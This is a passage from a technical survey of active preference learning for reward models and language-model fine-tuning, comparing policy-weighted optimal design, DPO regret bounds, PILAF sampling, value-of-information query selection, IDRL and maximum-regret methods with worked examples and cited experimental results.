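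The policy-weighted criterion chooses the design that minimises trace(WM⁻¹). A-optimality is the case W = I, and c-optimality is W = ccᵀ. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for large n, trace(WM⁻¹) also sets the lowest worst-case regret any estimator can achieve over a small neighbourhood of the true parameters, and constructs an estimator that achieves it.

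### Thoroughness and tone again

In the two-comparison example, suppose the best policy's responses to a prompt vary nine times as much in thoroughness as in tone, measured by standard deviation. Up to a constant factor, W = diag(81, 1). If all labels are equally noisy,

trace(WM⁻¹) = 81/λ + 9/(1 − λ)

This is smallest when the shares are proportional to 9 and 3, the square roots of the numerators, so three quarters of the labels go to thoroughness.

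| Design | Share of thoroughness comparisons | Weighted risk | Labels needed for the same regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-weighted | 3/4 | 144 | 1 |
| D-optimal | 1/2 | 180 | 1.25 |
| A-optimal | 1/4 | 336 | 2.3 |
| E-optimal | 1/10 | 820 | 5.7 |

The E-optimal design spends nine tenths of the labels on tone, which is hard to measure and here hardly affects the policy.

Each classical design would be best for some other policy. With W = diag(w, 1), the best share is √w/(√w + 3). This gives the E-optimal design at w = 1/9, the A-optimal design at w = 1 and the D-optimal design at w = 9. As w grows, the share approaches 1, its value in the c-optimal design for thoroughness.

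D-optimality agrees with policy weighting at w = 9 because the diagonal entries of the D-optimal information matrix, diag(1/2, 1/18), are also in the ratio 9 to 1. More generally, the equivalence theorem implies that the D-optimal design also minimises trace(WM⁻¹) whenever W is proportional to the D-optimal M. This happens when the policy's responses vary across features in the same proportions as the comparisons in the D-optimal design. The two criteria give different designs when training produces a policy that varies much more in some features than in others, relative to the D-optimal design.

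The equivalence theorem also limits how bad D-optimality can be. For every available comparison x, the D-optimal matrix M_D satisfies xᵀM_D⁻¹x ≤ d, where d is the number of features. The information matrix of any other design is therefore at most d times M_D in every direction, so trace(WM_D⁻¹) is at most d times the best achievable value for any W. With two features, a D-optimal design needs at most twice as many labels as the policy-weighted one. With 128 features it could need up to 128 times as many, which happens when regret depends on only one of 128 unrelated features. A- and E-optimality have no such limit, as the factor of 5.7 in the table shows.

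Like D-optimality, the policy-weighted criterion doesn't depend on the units of the features, because changing the units changes both W and M, and the changes cancel in the trace.

### When the policy is greedy

A greedy policy has no KL penalty, and its regret on a single prompt is not quadratic in the reward error. Consider two responses whose rewards differ by 1. An error in the fitted difference causes no regret unless it reverses their order, in which case the regret is 1. If the standard error of the fitted difference is 0.5, the order reverses 2.3% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.023. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error and reduce the expected regret to about 0.00003, whereas under a quadratic law it would fall only fourfold.

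Averaged over many prompts, though, regret is usually quadratic in the reward error again. If the standard error is s, expected regret is largest at margins of about 0.75s. At smaller margins, picking the wrong response loses little reward, and at larger ones the error rarely flips the order. If the margins are spread smoothly down to zero, the share of prompts in this range and the loss on each are both proportional to s. The average regret is then proportional to s², or 1/n, and almost all of it comes from near ties.

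As β falls, W likewise shifts towards near ties. When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a squared error in their reward difference has weight p(1 − p)/(2β), where p is the optimal policy's probability of giving the first response. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces this weight from 0.098 to 0.0002 when the rewards differ by 1, but raises it from 0.125 to 1.25 when they are equal.

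When β is small, however, the approximation holds only for small errors. Suppose β is 0.1, the margin is 1, and the fitted difference is too low by 1.5, which reverses the order. The quadratic formula predicts a regret of 0.0005, but the actual regret is 0.99. Errors of this size are common when labelling begins, so the criterion is least reliable when the developer has the fewest labels. The margin-weighted design of Zhao and Jun is meant to prevent such reversals, but it ignores how much each one would increase the policy's regret.

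### Bounds for DPO

Han and colleagues prove that the trace governs the regret of a policy trained with DPO when the developer selects all pairs in advance from the reference policy's responses. Their weight matrix is the policy's Fisher information, which for a log-linear policy is the covariance of the features, as above.

The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the optimal policy belongs to the class being trained, and that the model's scores are bounded and smooth. The design must provide some information in every direction that comparisons can reveal, and the DPO objective must have a unique minimum with unlimited data. The proof also assumes feature separation, which means that for every prompt and every learnable direction, two of the candidate responses differ by at least a fixed amount along that direction. This is restrictive because eight responses to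 one prompt can differ in at most seven independent directions, so a model with 128 learnable directions cannot satisfy the assumption with eight candidates per prompt.

Under these assumptions, once n is large enough, the regret of the DPO policy is with high probability at most

(C/n) × trace(IΣ⁻¹)

Here I is the policy's Fisher information at the optimum, and Σ is the information matrix without the noise factor p(1 − p). For the lower bound, Han and colleagues average over a smooth prior on the true parameters. Every method of turning the labels into a policy then has an expected regret of at least a smaller constant times the same trace, divided by n. A design with a large trace therefore leads to high expected regret with every training method, not only DPO.

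The two bounds match only up to constants, and the constants can be large. In the proof for general neural policies, C grows in proportion to the number of learnable directions. The constants also absorb the noise factor that Σ omits, so the bounds can't be used to tell which of two designs is better if their traces are fairly close. The result of Du and colleagues is sharper because it keeps the noise factor and has an exact constant, but it holds only in the limit of large n.

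A developer can't compute the trace before labelling, because it depends on the optimal policy. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead, arguing that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. They prove that the resulting plug-in design has a trace within a constant factor of the optimum. This guarantee is also loose, because the factor in the proof is more than 10 million with eight responses per prompt and scores between −1 and 1. The support for the plug-in design therefore comes from experiments.

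### Experiments with the weighted design

Han and colleagues' first synthetic experiment defines a policy as a probability distribution over a list of items with no features. The reference policy strongly favours some items, and the true rewards are close together. They compare four ways to choose pairs: the ideal design computed from the true parameters, the plug-in design, uniform sampling, and sampling items in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. The plug-in design had almost the same regret as the ideal one. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and reference-weighted sampling did poorly and hardly improved with a larger budget. The four methods ranked in the same order in a second experiment with prompts and features.

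Likely responses matter most under the criterion, but reference weighting gives unlikely ones too few labels. In a simplified case where the developer can measure each item's reward separately with equal noise, the policy-weighted share of an item with probability π is proportional to √(π(1 − π)). An item with a probability of 1% then gets about a fifth as many labels as one with a probability of 50%. Reference weighting gives it only a fiftieth as many, which leaves its reward so uncertain that the fitted policy may greatly overuse it.

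The next test used the language model GPT-2-large to write film reviews in the style of IMDb, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first version, the model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The weighted design selected 175 of these pairs, while the benchmark took the first 175. In the second version, the model wrote eight responses to each of 175 prompts. The design selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, while the benchmark compared the first two responses. The weighted design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference policy in both versions, averaged over 30 runs in the first and 80 in the second.

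The largest test used 160,800 labeled comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on 50% or 60% of them, selected either by the design or by taking the first comparisons in the pool. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. Models trained on the design's selection won more often than those trained on the first comparisons, at both percentages and all three sampling temperatures. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so its standard error is up to 2.2 percentage points.

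None of these tests compares the criterion with D-optimality. The language-model experiments compare it with arbitrary selections, which according to the appendix were the first pairs or the first two responses. If the dataset is not in random order, its first half might also be unrepresentative. The results show that a design based on features can beat selection without one, but not how much of the gain comes from W.

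In the appendix, with two responses per prompt, the estimate of W is an average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the candidate pairs themselves, where p comes from an approximation to the reference policy. Minimising the trace therefore minimises the average prediction variance over the pool, with more weight on pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference policy. This criterion is close to V-optimality. It uses no information about how training will change the policy, which is another reason for caution.

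Du and colleagues include D-optimality in their tests, which use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Most of the labels they collect come from language models acting as judges, and their own method also accounts for the judges' biases. They estimate regret against a reward model fitted to separate human votes.

| Selection rule | Estimated regret (thousandths) |
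|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 |
| Policy-weighted, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 |

Policy weighting alone did worse than D-optimality here. It did better only when combined with the bias adjustment, so this test doesn't show an advantage from W alone either. The setting also left little room for an advantage, because the reward had only two features, and in theory D-optimality can then lose by at most a factor of two. All four rules predicted held-out human votes with 58.2% to 58.3% accuracy.

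### Changing which responses are sampled

Another approach changes the responses themselves. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, start from a mismatch between two gradients. Let Δr\* be the true reward difference between two sampled responses and Δr the difference that the current model implies. The gradient that would increase J fastest gives each pair a weight of

Δr\* − Δr

The gradient that DPO follows gives it a weight of

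σ(Δr\*) − σ(Δr) ≈ p(1 − p)(Δr\* − Δr)

where p = σ(Δr). DPO therefore pays too little attention to pairs that the model considers lopsided, relative to what would improve the policy most.

PILAF compensates by sampling such pairs more often. Half the time, it draws both responses from the current policy π. Otherwise, it draws one from a policy proportional to π exp(r) and the other from one proportional to π exp(−r), where r is the reward implied by the current policy. In the exact version, this mixture scales each pair's ordinary sampling frequency in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the unwanted factor. Relative to a tied pair, a pair with an implied reward difference of 3 comes up about 5.5 times as often as under ordinary sampling. The DPO gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of J, apart from a second-order error.

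For a language model, the two shifted policies are easy to approximate one token at a time. For the first, the developer multiplies the current model's next-token scores by 1 + β and subtracts β times the reference model's scores. For the second, the developer multiplies the current model's scores by 1 − β and adds β times the reference model's scores. Generating a pair takes as much compute as three ordinary generations on average, instead of two, and the labelling cost stays the same.

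The statistical theorem of Feng and colleagues reconciles this with optimal design, which avoids lopsided pairs because their labels provide little information. When the sampling frequency is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), the noise factor cancels out of the information matrix as well, and M becomes proportional to W. The estimation error is then smallest in the directions to which the policy is most sensitive. With high probability, the regret is at most of order d/n, a rate that does not depend on the true reward.

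Making M proportional to W does not in general minimise trace(WM⁻¹), although Feng and colleagues describe the scheme as optimal. In the thoroughness and tone example, the scheme requires a thoroughness share of 9/10 and gives a weighted risk of 180, which is no better than the D-optimal design and 25% worse than the policy-weighted one. Matching W puts too many labels on the features that matter most, because each further label on a feature reduces its variance by less than the last.

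They trained Llama-3.1-8B at β = 0.1, with another reward model in place of human labellers. In the iterative version, the developer collects a large batch of labels and retrains before collecting the next batch. In the online version, new labels arrive at every training step. The table gives the final value of J, where higher is better.

| Source of the two responses | Iterative | Online |
|---|---|---|
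| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the model's own implied reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the iterative version, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training and saved about 40% of the labels and computing. It improved J by 1.38 over ordinary sampling. Of this gain, 1.02 came from a smaller KL penalty, because the policy stayed closer to the reference policy, and 0.36 came from higher reward. Real labellers might not follow the Bradley–Terry model as closely as the simulated ones did.

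In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du analyse a related sampler, assuming that training uses exact gradients. At each step, the error shrinks by a constant factor with uniform sampling, while the number of correct digits roughly doubles with their sampler. Exact gradients have no label noise, so this result concerns the number of training steps and doesn't show how many labels the sampler would save.

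PILAF and the plug-in design of Han and colleagues suit different stages. Before the first round of training, the current policy is the reference policy, so the implied reward is zero and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. The plug-in design applies in that first round.

### Asking about current behaviour

In robotics, a much simpler rule has a similar purpose. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that store their past behaviour in a buffer, from which the algorithm picks clips for people to compare. In its first example, an agent has to cross a square to reach a goal. Both random selection and selection by disagreement among reward models mostly chose clips of behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. Labels on those clips may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to improve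 the policy.

To fix this, they choose clips at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. They also train more often on recent experience and cut each labelled clip into shorter ones to get more data. The full method, QPA, learned faster than two established methods, PEBBLE and SURF, on all six simulated locomotion tasks. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, the selection rule alone also helped. A program with access to the true reward provided all the labels.

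They also tested whether labelling some older behaviour would help, in case it included good actions that the current policy had abandoned. Choosing 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole buffer made the results worse. This may not hold for tasks where the agent must find a rare success, or where old behaviour includes rare accidents.

This kind of misalignment doesn't explain why disagreement sampling failed for Christiano and colleagues. According to Hu and colleagues, it doesn't arise in on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour, and they classify Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method as on-policy.

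Restricting the pool of candidate pairs can have much the same effect as weighting the criterion. If all the pairs come from the current policy, their comparison vectors vary in the directions in which that policy varies, so even an unweighted design tends to measure the features relevant to the policy. The unweighted design of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues partly accounts for the policy in this way, because its pool comes from policies trained on plausible rewards.

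### Estimating W before the policy exists

W depends on the optimal policy, which depends on the θ that the labels are meant to estimate. Plugging in the reference policy instead can give very wrong weights when β is small. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses only 0.1% of the time, the reward difference is 1 and β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives that response about 96% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) in W is then 0.001 under the reference policy but 0.042 under the optimal one, so the plug-in design underweights this reward difference about 40-fold. If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, the plug-in design overweights the difference, because the factor is 0.25 under the reference policy and 0.00005 under the optimal one. It then collects labels for a choice that training would settle anyway.

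Rare responses will usually be missing from the pool, and no choice of pairs can fix this. For example, a response with a probability of 0.1% appears among eight samples less than 1% of the time.

One solution is to collect labels in rounds and estimate W again from each new policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a simple version where each round of DPO trains on responses from the current policy, without selecting among the pairs. They measure coverage by the smallest number C for which the feature covariance under the optimal policy is at most C times the covariance under the policy that supplies the responses. In the example with the rare response, C is about 40. If each batch is large enough, the next policy is closer to the optimal one, so C falls and the following batch is more informative. If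 all responses come from the reference policy, the number of labels needed for an error of ε can grow as C/ε². With fresh responses in each round, the initial C multiplies only log(1/ε).

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs only two rounds. The first uses a version of G-optimal design that the developer can compute before training, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers the optimal one. It makes sense to begin with an unweighted design because, while W is unknown, a D- or G-optimal batch limits the loss to a factor of d for any policy that training might produce, as long as the pool contains the relevant comparisons. If a design based on a wrong W gives one feature almost no labels and the trained policy turns out to depend on that feature, the regret can be arbitrarily large.

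*Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) takes a similar two-stage approach to an economic problem in which a government divides a limited subsidy budget among groups of people. The first wave of data comes from the design of an existing experiment on the Mexican welfare programme Progresa. The method uses those data to design the second wave, then sets the subsidies using both waves. The paper measures expected regret in cases where it is unclear which groups should receive any subsidy. In these cases, as with a greedy policy, a small error in the estimates can change which options the decision-maker selects.

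## Choosing questions by the value of their answers

The policy-weighted criterion scores a whole design by the average regret that remains after all the labels are in. A more general rule from decision theory, the expected value of information (EVOI), scores a single question by how much its answer should improve the decision on average. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues considered EVOI ideal for choosing comparisons.

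The idea comes from the statistics of business decisions, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed it in their 1961 textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated it with a company bidding for a contract. A clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest rival bid, and the company has to work out what that information is worth. It should pay only if the information might change its bid. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) cites Howard alongside Dennis Lindley, but Lindley's information gain doesn't depend on how the result is used.

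### Before and after the answer

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the best decision under current beliefs, and its expected reward.
2. For each possible answer, update the beliefs and find the best decision and its expected reward again.
3. Average the rewards from step 2, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtract the reward from step 1.

As a formula, with u(a) for the reward of decision a and r for the answer to question q,

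EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) maxₐ E[u(a) | r] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Suppose a developer must choose between two policies. One gives short answers, which earn a reward of 5 whatever users want. The other gives long answers, which earn 8 if users want detail and 2 if they don't. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that users want detail. Long answers then have an expected reward of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the best choice now is the policy that gives short answers, with a reward of 5.

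A labeller can compare a short answer with a long one, and the label matches what users want 80% of the time. The labeller picks the long answer with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That choice would raise the chance that users want detail to 73% and the expected reward of long answers to 6.36, so the developer would switch to them. Otherwise the developer keeps the short answers, worth 5. The expected reward with the label is 0.44 × 6.36 + 0.56 × 5 = 5.6, so the label is worth 0.6. A perfectly reliable label would be worth 1.2.

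Suppose the developer also has no idea whether users prefer British or American spelling, and both policies use British spelling. The answer would raise or lower the reward of both policies by the same amount, so it can't change the choice between them and has no value. But a label that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits of information about spelling and only 0.27 bits about detail, because the developer is slightly more uncertain about spelling. A developer who chose questions to maximise information gain would therefore ask about spelling first.

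EVOI is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the answer. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using EVOI to decide when to stop asking questions. A developer who can express reward in money would stop when no remaining question is worth more than its label costs.

### Two policies with an uncertain difference

Let D be the true value of policy A minus that of policy B, and suppose the developer's beliefs about D follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Without further information the developer picks A if m is positive and B if it is negative, which earns max(m, 0) relative to B. Someone who knew D would earn max(D, 0), whose average is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s). In this formula φ is the standard normal density, not a feature vector, and Φ is the corresponding cumulative probability. Subtracting gives the value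 of perfect information:

sφ(m/s) − |m|Φ(−|m|/s)

This is how much the developer loses on average by picking the policy that currently looks better. If m = 0 and s = 1, it equals 0.399. If m = 3 and s = 2, it equals 0.059. The second difference has four times the variance, but learning it exactly is worth only about a seventh as much, because A is probably better anyway.

A single noisy measurement of D is worth less. The same formula gives its value if we replace s with the standard deviation of the change in the estimate. The square of this standard deviation is the variance before the measurement minus the variance after it. The table assumes a noise variance of 1.

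| | m = 0, s = 1 | m = 3, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 1 | 4 |
| Information from one measurement (natural units) | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Value of one measurement | 0.282 | 0.035 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.399 | 0.059 |

Information gain favours the second measurement by more than two to one, and EVOI favours the first by eight to one.

These figures assume that the developer must pick one policy outright. With a KL penalty, the best policy shifts slightly after every relevant answer. In the quadratic approximation used for the policy-weighted criterion, the expected regret from uncertainty about θ with covariance Σ is trace(WΣ), so the value of a label is how much it reduces this trace. Choosing labels one at a time by the policy-weighted criterion is then the same as maximising EVOI.

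*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012) tested EVOI on film recommendations, using ratings of 1,003 films by 5,831 people. The system asked each of 1,000 people kept for testing to rate one more film before it made a recommendation. The loss was the difference between the person's ratings of their favourite available film and the recommended one. Questions chosen by EVOI reduced this loss significantly more than random questions did, especially for people who had rated few films. Asking about the films with the most varied ratings among other users did no better than asking at random. That rule ignores what the system already knows about the person, so the result is evidence against asking about divisive items but only weak evidence about information gain in general.

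### Asking about the options one might choose

EVOI takes a lot of computation, because each possible answer to each question requires a new search for the best decision. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) gives a shortcut for questions that ask a person to pick a favourite from a set. The best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, which is the set whose favourite has the highest expected reward.

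For two options and answers without noise, the argument is short. Once the developer knows which of the two is better, the developer can always deploy the winner. The decision after the answer is therefore worth at least

E[max(u(a₁), u(a₂))]

No pair can lead to a better expected result than the highest value of this expression. For any pair the developer asks about, each of the two answers leads to a best decision, and those two decisions form a pair whose expected maximum is at least as high as the expected result of the original question. The developer can therefore search for the pair with the highest expected maximum without working out the best decision after each answer.

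Suppose policy A is known to be worth 1. Policy B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while policy C has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the uncertainties are independent, the expected maximum is 1.40 for A and B, 1.35 for B and C, and 1.15 for A and C, so the best question compares A with B. C has a higher mean than B, but it is unlikely to be much better than A.

For larger sets, the developer can add one option at a time. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this method to suggest steps people can take to overturn an automated decision, such as a refused loan. If the answers are noise-free, a set built this way reaches at least 63% of the highest possible expected reward.

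Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove a similar result for a developer who has no prior probabilities, only a list of reward functions that fit the answers so far. If the developer aims to minimize worst-case loss, the best set to recommend is again the best set to ask about.

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) turns the expected maximum into a general rule for choosing comparisons and bounds how much reward the rule loses when answers are noisy. For pairs labelled according to the Bradley–Terry model, the expected reward after the answer is at most 0.28 below what the best question with a noise-free answer would achieve. This bound is useful only when a noise-free answer could raise expected reward by more than 0.28. In the case with m = 3 and s = 2, even perfect information is worth only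 0.059, so a useless question would also satisfy the bound. Noise can also make it better to ask about options that nobody would deploy, as in the linear bandit example of Soare and colleagues, and qEUBO cannot account for this.

Expected improvement, a popular alternative to qEUBO, scores options by how far they might exceed the best one found so far. When a measurement returns a number, measuring the current best again is unnecessary once its value is known. But a comparison only shows how two options rank, so the learner has to include the current best to find out whether another option beats it. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which expected improvement always leaves out the current best, and its regret never falls below a fixed positive amount. With qEUBO and a finite list of options, regret shrinks faster than 1/n under certain conditions, one of which rules out exact ties.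 A developer who already understands the current policy well should therefore keep comparing its responses with new ones.

Astudillo and colleagues tested the rule on six problems, including the design of a car cab, preferences over 100 kinds of sushi and an animation that should look like fire. After a set of random questions, each method chose 150 more, and a program gave noisy answers. When each question compared two options, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the car cab. It took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each question, compared with 13 to 25 seconds for one of the methods it beat, which selects questions for the information they provide about which option is best. With four options per question instead of two, qEUBO needed fewer questions to reach the same regret. All six problems have between four and seven adjustable parameters, far fewer than a neural policy has.

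### Computing cost, priors and single labels

When the decision is which policy to train, calculating the exact value of every question requires a training run for each possible answer. With a pool of 660,000 pairs and two possible answers each, choosing the first label would take 1.3 million runs. Boutilier and colleagues save time in film recommendation by computing in advance how much each rating could change the predictions for other films, which rules out many questions before the user arrives. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose ten robot comparisons at once, which shortens the wait between questions but increases the number needed.

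EVOI also depends heavily on the prior. When m = 3, if the developer believes that s is 1 when it should be 2, the value of perfect information appears to be 0.0004 instead of 0.059, about 150 times too low. The same mistake reduces the information gained by one measurement only from 0.80 to 0.35. A developer with an overconfident reward model may therefore stop asking questions while the policy is still wrong, and without more labels nothing will correct the model.

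Another difficulty is that EVOI usually values each question as if it were the last. Suppose that in the example of short and long answers, labels match what users want only 60% of the time. If the labeller picks the long answer, the chance that users want detail rises to 50% and the expected reward of long answers rises to 5. This equals the reward of short answers, so the label has no value. Two independent labels are worth 0.144, because there is a 24% chance that both favour the long answer, which would raise its expected reward to 5.6. A developer who buys labels one at a time, and only when each is worth its price, would therefore never buy the first.

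A KL penalty lessens this problem. If the reference policy gives short and long answers equally often and β = 1, the same single label is worth about 0.04, because the policy can shift partway towards long answers.

The value of a question can also depend on which others are asked. Boutilier and colleagues point out that two ratings may together greatly change the predictions for a user even though neither would change them alone. A full solution considers every possible sequence of questions and answers, which quickly becomes intractable. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) instead estimates the value of many tests together using the statistical properties of large samples. Because EVOI doesn't always have diminishing returns, greedy selection loses the guarantee it has for D-optimality.

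### Information about the difference that matters

A compromise that takes less computation is to measure information gain only for the quantity that affects the decision. David MacKay proposed this in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), a paper on fitting curves to data. Maximising information about the curve's parameters tends to place measurements at the far ends of the input range, where predictions are most uncertain. He suggested instead maximising information about the curve's values in the region where someone will use it.

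Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to policies. They illustrate their method, IDRL, with a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps through a small maze. Only two routes could be best. Both pass a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, which lie on different routes. A robot trying to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

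The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the current beliefs and train a policy on each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return (total reward) is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer provides the most information about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs, renew the candidates if there is time, and return to step 2.

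At the end, the developer trains a final policy on the average reward function under the current beliefs. Lindner and colleagues considered maximising information about which policy is best, but this would require a probability for every possible policy and would waste questions on distinguishing policies with almost the same return.

When beliefs are normal, steps 2 and 3 become simple formulas. Let c be the difference between the total feature vectors that the two candidates collect on average, so that their returns differ by cᵀθ. If θ has covariance H⁻¹, the difference has variance cᵀH⁻¹c. The entropy of a normal distribution increases with its variance, so step 2 picks the pair with the largest variance. If the answer measures xᵀθ with a noise variance of 1, it changes the covariance to (H + xxᵀ)⁻¹. Step 3 therefore chooses x to

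minimise cᵀ(H + xxᵀ)⁻¹c

This is c-optimality for the difference between the two candidates, applied to one question at a time. The formula for updating an inverse shows how much each question reduces the variance:

(cᵀH⁻¹x)²/(1 + xᵀH⁻¹x)

The numerator is the squared covariance between the reward difference in the question and the return difference between the candidates. If the two are uncorrelated, the question scores zero, even if its own uncertainty, xᵀH⁻¹x, is large. Lindner and colleagues describe IDRL as an adaptive relative of RAGE, Fiez and colleagues' algorithm for eliminating options in rounds.

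Step 2 of IDRL uses only the spread of a difference, not its mean, so IDRL does not maximise EVOI. Given the two pairs in the table above, it would choose the one with m = 3 and s = 2. The random draws in step 1 partly correct for this, because the worse-looking policy in that pair is better in only 7% of draws. With five draws, it becomes a candidate only 29% of the time.

### Better policies from worse reward models

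Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL in simulations where a program with access to the true reward answered the questions. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot in a corridor of 13 cells has to move to a goal and stop there. The program gave clips of the robot's movement a numerical rating, so these tasks don't involve comparisons. The table gives the regret after 20 questions.

| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
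|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates renewed 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, renewed 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, renewed twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain on the reward did no better than random choice. Its questions were spread over the whole corridor, while IDRL's began with clips near the starting point and moved on as the policy improved. In three smaller environments, IDRL also led to better policies, although its reward model usually had a larger average error over all states. In one of them, the agent can't control its movement in the first half of a chain of states, so learning the rewards there can't improve the policy.

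IDRL's advantage over information gain depends on how much of the reward is irrelevant to the policy. In a driving simulator with only a few features, where the questions were comparisons, IDRL was only slightly better.

The test closest to Christiano and colleagues' work used neural reward models, eight standard robotics tasks and 1,400 comparisons of clips. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than either uniform sampling or information gain. But it was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on Walker2d and worse than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah, the one task that Lindner and colleagues had used to tune the settings. IDRL could also choose from clips produced by its candidate policies, while the other methods could not. Removing these clips usually made IDRL perform worse, though it improved on Swimmer, so part of the difference between the methods comes from the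 pool of questions. Each average covers only five runs per task.

IDRL takes a lot of computing time. On the corridor tasks, it ran for about 40 hours, while the other methods ran for two or three. Training the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but led to the higher regret in the table. With neural reward models, IDRL took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the others. The extra computing is worthwhile if experts charge a lot for each answer, but for a large language model, several extra training runs could cost more than the labels they save.

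### Questions with the largest possible regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, directly account for the size of the possible loss when choosing questions. They sample possible reward weights and find the best path for a robot under each. For each pair of weight vectors, they calculate how badly each one's best path would do if the other were true. They add the two losses, multiply the sum by the probabilities of both weight vectors, and ask the user to compare the two paths from the highest-scoring pair. A pair with the same best path scores zero, even if the weights are very different.

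They compared the maximum-regret rule with one that maximises information about the weights, using 200 simulated runs per task, each with ten questions. In a simple driving task, the information rule produced more accurate estimates of the weights, but the maximum-regret rule led to better driving between the second and eighth questions. The information rule led to slightly better driving in the last two. With more driving features, results under the information rule improved little after six questions. After ten, its typical path was still about 5% worse than the best one, while most runs of the maximum-regret rule had almost converged by the eighth question.

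The two rules differed most clearly in tests with a delivery robot that had 19 weights, most of them penalties or rewards for passing through marked areas. The weight estimates were equally poor under both rules. But the maximum-regret rule found the best path in almost all runs after five questions, while the information rule's paths were still about 15% worse than the best on average after eight.

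The maximum-regret rule also produced easier questions, because it compares paths whose rewards differ a lot under plausible weights. In the simple driving task, simulated users picked the truly better path 94% of the time with the maximum-regret rule and 84% with the information rule.

Maximum regret performed worse in tests by Lindner and colleagues than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner's group had no access to the original code, and they measured regret as a difference instead of a ratio because a ratio makes no sense when rewards can be negative. The two studies, from 2020 and 2021, used only simulated answers, so neither shows how the methods work with people or language models.

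### When the decision comes later

The value of a question depends on which decisions the developer counts. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing an agent to buy flights. The best of her training flights is a non-stop daytime flight for $7. A reward function that penalises only price and stopovers ranks it first, so Alice doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Later, the agent buys a cheap overnight flight that she dislikes.

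Their method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her best option, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. For the training flights alone, this question has an EVOI of zero, because the $7 flight remains the best choice whatever she answers. Mindermann and colleagues therefore select questions by information gain about the reward, and measure success by regret in new environments.

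In simulations, they compared these questions with asking the designer to pick the best of 10,000 reward functions for the training environment. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments after as few as five answers, and actively selected questions reduced regret further. But no question can reveal what Alice thinks of overnight flights if none of the training flights leave at night.

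A developer could also include later decisions in EVOI by averaging over the environments where the policy might operate. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar extension of IDRL. IDRL learns only what matters in one environment, so its reward model may work poorly in others.

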